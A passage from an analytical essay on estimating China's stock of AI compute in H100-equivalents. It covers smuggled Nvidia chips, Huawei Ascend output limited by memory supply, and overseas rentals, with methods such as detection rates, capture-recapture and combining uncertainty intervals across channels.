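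A detection rate also applies only to the list it was estimated for. C4ADS (2026) searched trade records and found shipments worth perhaps 440 chips. Dividing 440 by a detection rate of 25 percent gives 1,760 chips, which is too low, because a single broker in Epoch AI's list handled 4,800. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, C4ADS found less than 0.1 percent of the smuggled chips.

Even within one list, large schemes are probably uncovered at a different rate from small ones. Suppose investigators and reporters eventually uncover half of the compute in large schemes but only a tenth of the compute in small ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed, at 252,000 H100e, would then imply 504,000 in large schemes, and the other 30,000 would imply 300,000 in small ones. The total before any discounts would be 804,000, compared with 1,128,000 if the rate were 25 percent for all schemes. These rates are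 invented, but because Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of the listed compute, the rate for large schemes matters far more than the overall average.

A fixed coverage rate also makes the estimate jump when a new case becomes public. US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026. An analyst applying a fixed rate of 25 percent would have got an estimate in April twice as large as in February, although the amount of past smuggling had not changed. The indictment should have raised the analyst's estimate of the coverage rate as well as the reported sum.

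The tally has become less certain since April. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia told reporters that it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Grunewald points out that it hasn't disclosed how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and outsiders don't know how much those shipments overlap with its own purchases.

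An analyst who believes Nvidia and doubts the new allegation would cut the tally to 171,000 H100e. One who includes both allegations could raise it to 522,000, counting each of the 240,000 chips as one H100e and assuming that they all arrived by the end of 2025. If both analysts assumed the same detection rate, their final estimates would also differ by a factor of three.

### Counting sellers

Because sellers of banned Nvidia chips advertise openly in China, a researcher can count them. This allows an estimate that doesn't need a detection rate for smugglers:

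chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per year

Grunewald and Fist applied it to 2024. They started from the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of about 70 distributors and assumed that the true number could be half or double, which gave a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each distributor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Their median estimate for the year was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent interval from about 20,000 to 800,000.

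A hand calculation comes close to this result. If both inputs are lognormal, their medians are about 75 vendors and 130 chips per vendor a month, or about 1,560 a year. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips a year, and combining the two spreads gives an interval from roughly 19,000 to 750,000. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of vendors. Sales records from a handful of typical vendors would therefore narrow the estimate far more than another month spent counting online shops.

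The estimate therefore depends on what a typical vendor sells. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor. At that rate, seventy vendors would sell 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. Grunewald and Fist used that average as the bottom of their range rather than the middle, arguing that a few vendors sell far more than the rest. They point to single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips and to vendors who described monthly orders in the hundreds. They concede that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, so the typical vendor would sell fewer chips than the coverage suggests.

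Later evidence suggests that CNAS was right about the biggest sellers. According to the *Financial Times*, one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for that market, this would be about 9,600 chips, or an annual rate of 38,000. A few sellers of that size could sell more than all the others combined, but these sales were in 2025, when demand was unusually high, and the CNAS estimate was for 2024.

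Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings were likely fake and two middlemen could advertise the same servers. The estimate covers chips on sale in December 2024, which could be more or less than a year's sales.

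Their model includes a second smuggling route, in which a real cloud company in Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk and secretly sends some of them to China. It allows for one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. For example, three companies that each bought 30,000 chips and diverted 60 percent would add 54,000 chips to the total. The model uses only the small vendors in 75 percent of its runs and both routes in 20 percent. The remaining 5 percent allows for the whole framework being wrong. Later allegations against Megaspeed closely resemble the second route, so 20 percent may have been too low.

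In 2023 the same authors estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median was eleven times that many chips. They were right to respond to new evidence, but the size of the revision shows how little anyone knew about this market when the first estimates came out.

Epoch AI's resale model keeps the CNAS formula and extends it to 2025. It assumes 20 to 200 vendors that year, a wider range than for 2024, because fewer articles mentioned a number. For the months when the US restricted H20 sales, it assumes a vendor could sell at a rate of up to about 40,000 chips a year, to account for sellers like Gate of the Era. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling outside this market, so the model divides the result by the share of smuggled chips that passes through middlemen. The median for that share is 82 percent,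 which raises the estimate by about a fifth.

The model also needs an assumption about how far vendors' sales move together, and this choice can matter more than the data. CNAS drew one average volume for the whole market in each run, so in some runs every vendor's sales were very large. If the model drew each vendor separately, high and low draws would mostly cancel out and the total would hardly vary, making the estimate look far more certain than it is. Epoch AI used a middle option, combining a yearly shock shared by all vendors with separate variation for each. The average volume is the same in all three versions, and only the width of the interval changes.

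The resale model's median is about 700,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is higher than the CNAS figure partly because it covers a second year and partly because Epoch AI assumed newer chips. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's combined median of 169,000 chips is 24 percent above its rerun of the CNAS model, but 54 percent above it in H100e (159,000 against 103,000). The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 percent and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells.

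### Averaging the two models

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. One model estimates smuggling from the first step and the other from the second, so their results should roughly agree, and they do. Epoch AI combines the 530,000 estimated from known diversion cases and the 700,000 estimated from resale into a headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gives the diversion model more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

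The combined median is 660,000, higher than the 615,000 average of the two models' medians, even though the model with the lower median gets extra weight. This is because Epoch AI averages the draws, not the medians. Each run takes one total from each model and averages them. Both distributions have a long tail of very high totals, which pulls their means well above their medians, to roughly 660,000 and 890,000. The averaged draws cluster around the means, which raises the combined median.

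Averaging the two models also narrows the interval. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only five and a half times for the combined estimate. A very low combined estimate requires low draws from both models at once, which is less likely than a low draw from one. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, higher than the low ends of the separate models, which are 180,000 and 230,000.

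Combining two independent lognormal distributions with the published medians and intervals, weighted 60 to 40, gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval from roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million. These figures almost exactly match those Epoch AI published. The weights are a guess, but the match suggests that Epoch AI modeled the errors on the two sides as roughly independent.

The two models' errors are probably not independent, because both models rely on some of the same newspaper investigations and on the same evidence about which chips smugglers favour. An analyst who suspected that one model was right and the other badly wrong, without knowing which, could pick one at random in each run and use its total instead of averaging the two. With the same weights, this gives a median just under 600,000 and an interval from about 190,000 to 1.9 million. The central estimate hardly changes, but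 the low end falls by a third. Epoch AI's 660,000 is therefore a reasonable best guess, but its interval is probably too narrow. The low end of that interval is just above the 282,000 from reported cases mostly because of the averaging, so the closeness of the two numbers doesn't confirm either of them.

### Measuring coverage from overlapping lists

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if someone could measure the coverage rate. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them, release them, and later catch another 80. If 20 of the 80 have marks, the first catch must have covered about a quarter of the lake's fish, so there are about 400. This is capture-recapture, and with two lists the formula is

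estimated total = length of list A × length of list B ÷ number on both lists

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) applies the two-list formula to people killed by US police in eight years between 2003 and 2011. One official list had 3,620 deaths, another had 3,385, and 1,681 deaths were on both. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 7,290 deaths, of which nearly 2,000 would have been on neither list.

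This assumes that being on one list makes a death no more or less likely to be on the other. Lum and Ball doubted that, because a killing that got into the news was more likely to reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. They couldn't measure the size of this effect with only two lists, so they took it from studies of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had at least three. This raised the estimate to about 10,000.

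Epoch AI's study also contains a diversion list totaling 282,000 H100e and a resale list totaling about 53,000. Of the resale total, 44,000 comes from the *Financial Times*' finding that smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of chips while the US was restricting the H20. Five cases, totaling about 9,200 H100e, are on both lists. With these numbers, the formula gives 1.6 million H100e.

That estimate is right only if none of the *Financial Times*' 44,000 chips are also on the diversion list, and Epoch AI can't tell whether any are. The newspaper repeatedly described Supermicro servers as popular on the black market, and some of these may be the servers in the Supermicro indictment. It also mentioned Dell and Asus, but didn't give each brand's share. If half of the 44,000 chips are already on the diversion list, the overlap grows to about 31,000 and the estimate drops to 480,000. If all of them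 are, every chip on the resale list is also on the diversion list, and the estimate falls to 282,000. The range from 282,000 to 1.6 million is as wide as Epoch AI's published interval, so capture-recapture doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

Epidemiologists have a milder version of this problem. In *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) consider lists of diabetics in which typing errors hide some of the matches. Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too large. They proposed methods for estimating the error rate together with the total. These methods suit lists in which each entry is a named patient, but a report of "over $1 billion" worth of chips has no named entries to match.

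Even the five known matches are poor evidence. They are on both lists because the same reporting covered both ends of the deal, so the two sightings are not independent. Chips are also shipped in batches, so an order for 2,400 H100s is closer to one observation than to 2,400, and five observations are too few for a useful estimate.

A third list would help in principle, as it did for Lum and Ball. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But a gap between two customs totals doesn't identify individual servers, so it can't be matched against the other lists.

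Serial numbers would solve the matching problem. Grunewald and Fist drafted a US rule that would require owners to report serial numbers when more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved within three months. If investigators also recorded the serial numbers of smuggled chips found in China, they could match the two lists.

### Working from a scarce part

For Chinese chips, an analyst can avoid seizures and news reports and look at what the factories need. Huawei's AI chips have mostly used high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies on top of one another. China has been short of it since US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. If memory is the scarcest part, it determines how many chips Huawei can finish:

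chips = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the restrictions and their enforcement. A typical stack in China's stockpile holds 16 gigabytes, and the Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so each chip needs eight stacks. At a packaging yield of 70 percent, meaning that 70 percent of chips still work after the factory has joined the processor and memory, seven million stacks are enough for about 610,000 chips. If the true number of stacks is 6.75 million, which also rounds to seven million, they are enough for about 590,000 chips. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.77 H100e per chip, 590,000 chips equal about 450,000 H100e.

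Seven million stacks is only part of the supply. Patel and colleagues put China's whole stockpile of foreign memory at 13 million stacks and calculated that it was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would make 1.625 million chips, so their figure leaves almost no room for failed packages. At a yield of 70 percent, the same memory would make about 1.14 million chips. None of these figures is a yearly output, because the stockpile is a one-off and Huawei spread its use over two or three years.

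Epoch AI estimated how many stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei had received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By then, Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, which together contain 6.1 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei must have used 7.6 million stacks to make them. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

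The yield affects this calculation twice, because a lower yield means Huawei has already used more memory and will get fewer chips from the rest. The answer drops from 280,000 to 150,000 with a yield of 70 percent and rises to 410,000 with 90 percent. An analyst who subtracts one large estimate from another should always test how much the result changes with the assumptions, since a small percentage error in either estimate can be a large share of the difference.

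Production figures for 2025 offer a partial check. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 Ascend chips that year, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates a total of 800,000. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies only about 300,000 for 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis' 653,000. Bloomberg's 600,000 doesn't confirm the 590,000 from the memory calculation, because it is a plan for a single year, while the 590,000 is the number of chips a particular batch of memory could support.

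For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to collapse. They thought that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that without more foreign memory Huawei could not reach a million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
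| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, helped by memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory supports 240,000 chips, so SemiAnalysis' forecast looks about right. Huawei got around the HBM shortage by designing a chip that uses slower memory instead. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for running leading language models at scale, but Huawei's chip is for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the model reads the input and memory speed matters less. A bottleneck limits production only until engineers design around it, and Huawei was mass-producing this chip by early 2026, little more than a year after the restrictions took effect.

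The figure for Chinese memory is sensitive to assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats published forecasts of CXMT's capacity as levels reached at the end of each year, and it allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Without these two assumptions, the estimate for 2026 would be four times as high, and the same factories would appear to support nearly a million chips.

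The table includes 80,000 chips with memory smuggled in 2026, and about 150,000 of the 910Cs depend on memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI estimated these amounts by treating unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, as sales of smuggled memory and dividing it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Other smugglers may not appear in any published accounts, and an analyst who wanted to include them would need a detection rate for memory too.

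## How to combine reported and inferred figures in one total

An analyst can't simply add a floor from reports to an estimate from a model, because the model usually covers the reported chips too. The best way to combine them depends mainly on how reliable the reports are. The same problem arises in adding up whole channels, since legal imports are well documented and overseas rentals are mostly guesswork.

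### Joining a floor to a model

The safest choice is to report the two figures separately. For overseas rentals in the spring of 2026, documented deals give a lower bound of about 44,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk's model gives a median of 1,026,000. Reporting them separately requires no assumption about how they are related, and it shows that the lower bound is only about 4 percent of the median.

The 1,026,000 is the model's median, so there is an even chance that the true figure is higher. Readers may mistake it for an upper bound because they tend to take any two numbers for the ends of a range. King does intend her figures of 670,000 and 9 million as the ends of a range. Kondi published only a lower bound, which is enough to show that banned chips still reach China, but not how many.

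If readers need a single number, the analyst can add an estimate of what is missing:

total = floor + estimated unreported amount

The result can't drop below the floor, but the method requires an estimate that leaves out everything the floor already counts. It works best when little is missing. For example, ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000. If their chips are about as fast as those of T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, each chip is worth 0.15 H100e, and 20,000 of them would add 3,000 H100e to a channel of 904,000. Even if the chips were five times as fast as assumed, they would add less than 2%.

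For overseas rentals, where much of the data is missing, ChinaTalk gave each known project or group of data centres a range and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. The multiplier is the reciprocal of the coverage rate, so a factor of 1.5 means that a third of the compute is undiscovered.

A multiplier assumes that undiscovered deals grow in proportion to the known ones, so revising the size of one huge deal also changes the allowance for undiscovered deals. Suppose the known rentals come to 600,000 H100e, of which 500,000 are in the ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 900,000, including 300,000 for undiscovered deals. If the Johor cluster then turns out to be half as big, the known rentals drop to 350,000 and the total to 525,000. The allowance shrinks from 300,000 to 175,000, although nobody has learned anything about the undiscovered deals. Adding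 a fixed 300,000 instead would give a total of 650,000. It is better to count the giant clusters one by one and apply the multiplier only to smaller deals, because another cluster the size of Johor would be hard to miss on satellite images.

Finally, the analyst can run the model and discard every result below the floor, which is called truncation. This is legitimate if the floor is certain and the model doesn't already rely on the same reports. Often it changes nothing. For example, ChinaTalk's interval for rentals starts at 600,000, so a floor of 44,000 would remove practically no results. If a solid floor rules out half of a model's results, the model is wrong, and the analyst should rebuild it instead of keeping the rest.

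Truncating at a doubtful floor is a mistake. Take an invented model of smuggling with a median of 400,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval from 160,000 to 1 million, and compare it with the 282,000 H100e of alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's tally. If the model's results are lognormal, the options are:

| Treatment of the 282,000 | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 400,000 | 160,000 to 1,000,000 |
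| Treat it as a certain floor | 480,000 | 300,000 to 1,080,000 |
| Give it a 60 percent chance of being a valid floor | 450,000 | 210,000 to 1,050,000 |

The last row takes 60 percent of its results from the truncated model and 40 percent from the original. Its median is fairly close to the truncated model's, but its low end is much lower. The truncated model rules out a total of 200,000, which isn't safe because the tally is only 171,000 without the disputed Megaspeed chips.

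A doubtful lower bound should shift the distribution upwards but not truncate it at that value. When the doubts concern particular cases, it is more precise to give each case its own range in the model, as Epoch AI did for Supermicro and Megaspeed.

### A total from four channels

ChinaTalk's estimate of April 2026 is the most complete public attempt to add everything up. It combines four channels:

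| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' filings and chip prices |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Two simulations |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Analysts' estimates for Huawei, company reports for some others |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known projects |

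The central estimates add up to 2,842,000, which ChinaTalk rounds to 2.8 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

At most about 664,000 H100e, or 23 percent of the total, comes from company filings, even if every domestic figure except Huawei's counts as a filing. ChinaTalk writes that the domestic figures can come straight from company reports, but Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e, and its volumes are outside estimates. The 470,000 chips attributed to T-Head and the 200,000 attributed to Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip business, are also outside estimates. Some of the filings are out of date. The count for Iluvatar, one of the smaller designers, stops in June 2025, and those for Moore Threads and Enflame stop at about the same time.

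The smuggled channel is entirely inferred. It combines 140,000 H100e for 2024, taken from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), with 312,000 for 2025 from ChinaTalk's own simulation. CNAS (2025) describes its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases, "rather than a summation of confirmed smuggling cases". It also counted chips, not H100e. ChinaTalk treated each chip as one H100e because smugglers have little reason to carry weak ones, but Epoch AI puts the same estimate at 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower the channel's total by 37,000, which is small compared with the total's interval.

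Parts of the remote access estimate rest on firm evidence. ChinaTalk gave INF Tech a narrow range because the number of chips is known, and it used tender documents for some data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. But Southeast Asia contributes the most, with the Johor cluster as the biggest source of uncertainty, and the multiplier for undiscovered deals is a guess. Smuggling and remote access together make up 52 percent of the total, and Huawei another 25 percent.

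ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* restates the figure as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". That range covers this total and a separate ChinaTalk estimate based on demand. Its width is the gap between the two central estimates, not a measure of how far off both might be. A reader who mistook it for an uncertainty interval would think the total was known to within about 10 percent.

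### Adding the ranges

The four low ends in the table add up to 1,748,500 H100e, and the four high ends add up to 4,815,000. These sums nearly match the published interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the interval is consistent with all four errors moving together. In that case, if smuggling is at the bottom of its range, legal imports, Huawei's production and overseas rentals are also at the bottom of theirs.

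If the four errors were unrelated, this would almost never happen. Each channel has a 5 percent chance of being below its low end, so the chance that all four are is 0.05 multiplied by itself four times, or one in 160,000. Usually an overestimate in one channel would partly offset an underestimate in another. The standard shortcut for unrelated errors is to take the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, square the distances, add them, and take the square root. In thousands of H100e, that gives:

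downwards: √(65² + 258.5² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609

upwards: √(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203

Subtracting 609,000 from 2,842,000 for the low end and adding 1,203,000 to the same figure for the high end gives an interval of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. This interval is only 1.8 million wide, compared with about 3 million for the published one, even though both use the same evidence.

Smuggling and remote access account for 96 percent of the upward sum of squares, and legal imports for less than 1 percent, so perfect figures for legal imports would barely change the interval.

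The central estimates are medians, which can't simply be added either. Suppose that smuggling in each of two years was equally likely to be 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 H100e. The median for each year is 200,000. If the years are unrelated, there are nine equally likely combinations, with totals of 200,000, 300,000 (twice), 400,000, 500,000 (twice), 600,000 (twice) and 800,000. The median total is 500,000, which is 100,000 more than the sum of the two medians. The high values are further from the middle than the low ones, so a high year usually more than offsets a low year.

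The lowest total, 200,000, has a one-in-nine chance, although the lowest value in each year has a one-in-three chance. If the two years were always both low, both middle or both high, the total would be 200,000, 400,000 or 800,000, and the medians and the ends of the ranges would add up exactly.

ChinaTalk used plain addition within the smuggled channel as well. The low end of 193,500 is 17,500 for 2024 plus 176,000 for 2025, and the high end is 780,000 plus 565,000. Epoch AI later combined the same two years again, counting chips:

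| Estimate | Median (chips) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Both years by plain addition | 352,000 | 140,000 to 1,160,000 |
| Both years as combined by Epoch AI | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |

The median rises by 7 percent and the interval narrows from both sides. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates show the same pattern. Its medians are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, which add up to 639,000, but its median for the two years together is 663,000.

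The mean of a total equals the sum of the means of its parts, whatever the shape of the distributions and whether or not the errors are related. An analyst without a simulation should therefore add the means and treat a sum of medians as slightly low. The correction to ChinaTalk's total is small. If the errors are treated as unrelated, allowing for the long upper tails of smuggling and remote access gives a median of about 2.9 million instead of 2.84 million.

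### Which errors the channels share

The range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million if mistakes in one channel are likely to turn up in the others, and 2.2 to 4.0 million if they are not.

A wrong conversion factor is the clearest example of an error that affects more than one channel. ChinaTalk counts a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as 2.5 H100e. Its later article gives the B200 about 10 petaflops of dense 8-bit performance, which would make it equal to five H100e, but that figure is probably the chip's 4-bit speed, which is twice as high. Smuggling and remote access both include many Blackwells. If Blackwells supply half the compute in those two channels, using the wrong speed would overstate both and add about 740,000 H100e to the total. Legal imports and domestic chips wouldn't change, since neither includes Blackwells.

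Measuring compute in H100e also hides differences between chips, and adding the channels together makes those differences harder to see. ChinaTalk describes two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, many of them powerful and closely connected, and the other has about 7 million mostly weaker ones. Only the first can train the next generation of leading models. China's total partly resembles the second country's, since about 2.4 million domestic chips supply 904,000 H100e of it, so an analyst should always publish the figure for each channel next to the total.

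Analysts also share datasets, so their figures can agree because they contain the same error. ChinaTalk took its legal imports and its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and together these make up about 41 percent of its total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership estimates didn't properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other". This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent. It didn't affect the number of chips in China, but anyone who divided by the inflated total got a Chinese share that was too low.

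On 30 April, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to the same ownership data. Anyone who repeats ChinaTalk's sum with updated figures has to check whether the ownership data already includes the smuggled chips before adding them separately.

Some errors cancel out in the total. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and may also have smuggled some into China. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first couldn't find (about 111,000 H100e) could belong under remote access or smuggling. If an analyst puts them in the wrong channel, that channel is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, so the total is still right. Counting them in both channels would make the total about 111,000 H100e too high.

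The start-up Moonshot AI may be harder to classify. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes this. If the filings are right, the servers would be both smuggled and rented. They should count once, as smuggled chips, because the overseas rental category excludes hardware in China.

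When an analyst splits a channel into periods, the periods also tend to share errors. Epoch AI divided 2025 into the months before, during and after the US restrictions on the H20, and estimated sales in each. If three equal periods each had an error of plus or minus 60 percent and the errors were unrelated, the total for the year would have an error of only about 35 percent. That would be misleading, because splitting the year adds no information about smuggling. Epoch AI's resale model guards against this false precision with a yearly shock that moves all three periods together. Epoch AI set the size of the shock so that the relative spread for 2025 matched that for 2024.

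The four channels share some of their errors, but not all. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about 2.0 to 4.5 million, and even that correlation may be too high, because misclassified chips cancel out in the total. So the published interval is somewhat too wide if the ranges for the individual channels are right.

The input intervals may be too narrow. ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling in 2025 ends at 565,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's ends at 1,289,000. Using Epoch AI's median for the smuggled channel in both years would alone raise the total to about 3.05 million. Simple addition produces an interval that is too wide for its inputs, which partly offsets their narrowness. The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is therefore sensible to use, although simple addition is not a good justification for it.

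### What a new case should change

After US prosecutors charged the Supermicro employees in March 2026, ChinaTalk raised what it calls the lower bound of smuggling in its model. Its median for 2025 rose by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk probably raised the low end of one of its model's inputs, which moved the whole distribution. Simply truncating its earlier results can't explain the new median of 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts the whole Supermicro case as about 141,000 H100e. If ChinaTalk's earlier results had the same relative spread as its later ones, discarding everything below 141,000 would have raised the median only to about 247,000. To reach 312,000, ChinaTalk would have had to discard everything below about 250,000, more than half of its results, but its new interval starts at 176,000.

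That was the better choice, because the indictment doesn't provide a clear floor. The only servers that prosecutors explicitly say reached China were worth $510 million, or about 29,000 H100e at the average for the case. Half of the $2.5 billion would be about 70,000 H100e. Truncating at either figure would have barely changed the estimate, since both are far below the median of 240,000. The indictment mattered because it showed that a single scheme could be far larger than most previously known schemes.

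It is less obvious how much of the new evidence should go into the total and how much into the detection rate. If the allegations are accurate, the two are linked:

detected smuggling = total smuggling × detection rate

When detected smuggling doubles, an analyst should raise the estimates of both total smuggling and the detection rate, and raise the less certain one more. If one of them is certain, as the total might be from sales records, the estimate of the other has to double.

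If both are roughly lognormal and their errors are unrelated, there is an exact rule. Let *a* be the logarithm of the top of the total's interval divided by the bottom, and let *b* be the same for the detection rate. Then:

share of the increase that goes to the total = a² ÷ (a² + b²)

The interval for the total has to come from evidence other than the detected cases. Epoch AI's estimate from sellers can serve as an illustration. The top of its interval is ten times the bottom, and the top of a 10 to 60 percent interval for the detection rate is six times the bottom. In base-10 logarithms, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.78, so 62 percent of any increase in detected smuggling, on the logarithmic scale, goes to the total. If detected smuggling doubles, the estimated total rises by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.62, or 54 percent, and the detection rate rises by 30 percent, from 24.5 to about 32 percent,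 which together account for the doubling (1.54 × 1.30 = 2).

The Supermicro case doubled Epoch AI's tally, from 141,000 to 282,000 H100e. By this rule, ChinaTalk's increase of 30 percent was cautious. It attributes a little under two-fifths of the surprise to a larger total and the rest to a higher detection rate. That increase is defensible for an analyst who thinks large schemes usually come to light eventually, but too small for one who thinks prosecutors found this one by luck.

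How a case came to light should also affect the split. If the government hires more investigators and the number of cases doubles, a higher detection rate is the natural explanation. If the same few officers find twice as much smuggling, it has probably grown or was always larger than analysts thought. A confession that reveals years of old shipments raises the detection rate for those years but is little evidence of the current rate.

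Evidence that doesn't depend on investigators is especially useful here. Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records is one example, because the gap between the records doesn't grow when prosecutors bring more charges. If cases involving Malaysia doubled while the gap stayed the same, the analyst should attribute most of the increase to a higher detection rate. If the gap also doubled, the analyst should raise the estimated total.

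## How to check the result against ceilings and independent evidence

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e depends mostly on inference, so it needs testing. One test is whether an estimate fits under a ceiling, such as the number of chips available. Another is whether independent evidence, such as government statistics or rooftop cooling equipment, leads to a similar answer.

### King's ceiling for rented chips

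King gets her upper limit for overseas rentals by starting with almost every advanced AI chip sold and removing those that Chinese companies can't be renting:

| Step | H100e removed | H100e left |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | – | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds | 4 million | 16 million |
| Remove chips that US frontier labs use | 5 million | 11 million |
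| Sort out the "Other" buyers | 2 million | 9 million |

The "Other" buyers are all of Nvidia's customers except the largest technology companies, the cloud company CoreWeave, and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of them presumably bought chips for their own use and have none to rent out.

The rules for a floor apply in reverse to a ceiling. Counting a chip twice does no harm, but the analyst has to round the starting total up and every deduction down. King's inputs are mostly best guesses. Epoch AI, her source for chip ownership, puts Google's custom chips at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval reaching 4.5 million, so Google alone could raise the ceiling by half a million. Her list of cloud providers also doesn't mention Amazon, one of the biggest. If she left out Amazon's chips, the ceiling is too low.

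The deduction for US labs is uncertain too, because analysts often know a lab's megawatts but not its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which a lab adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and A100s, at 1,000 watts. If the lab bought the two chips in the same proportion, it would have 40,000 of each, or about 53,000 H100e. If it bought only H100s, it would have about 67,000. If analysts assume the labs' chips are newer than they are, they deduct too much and set the ceiling too low.

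King's ceiling of 9 million is 13 times her lower figure of 670,000 and about 200 times the 44,000 that documented deals support, but it is still useful for judging the estimates in between. ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 would mean that Chinese companies rent about a ninth of the available chips, which is plausible. At 3 million they would be renting a third, and it would be strange for so little of that to be public. The ceiling is also about nine times the compute that Chinese companies own, so we can't tell from ownership data alone how much they are able to use.

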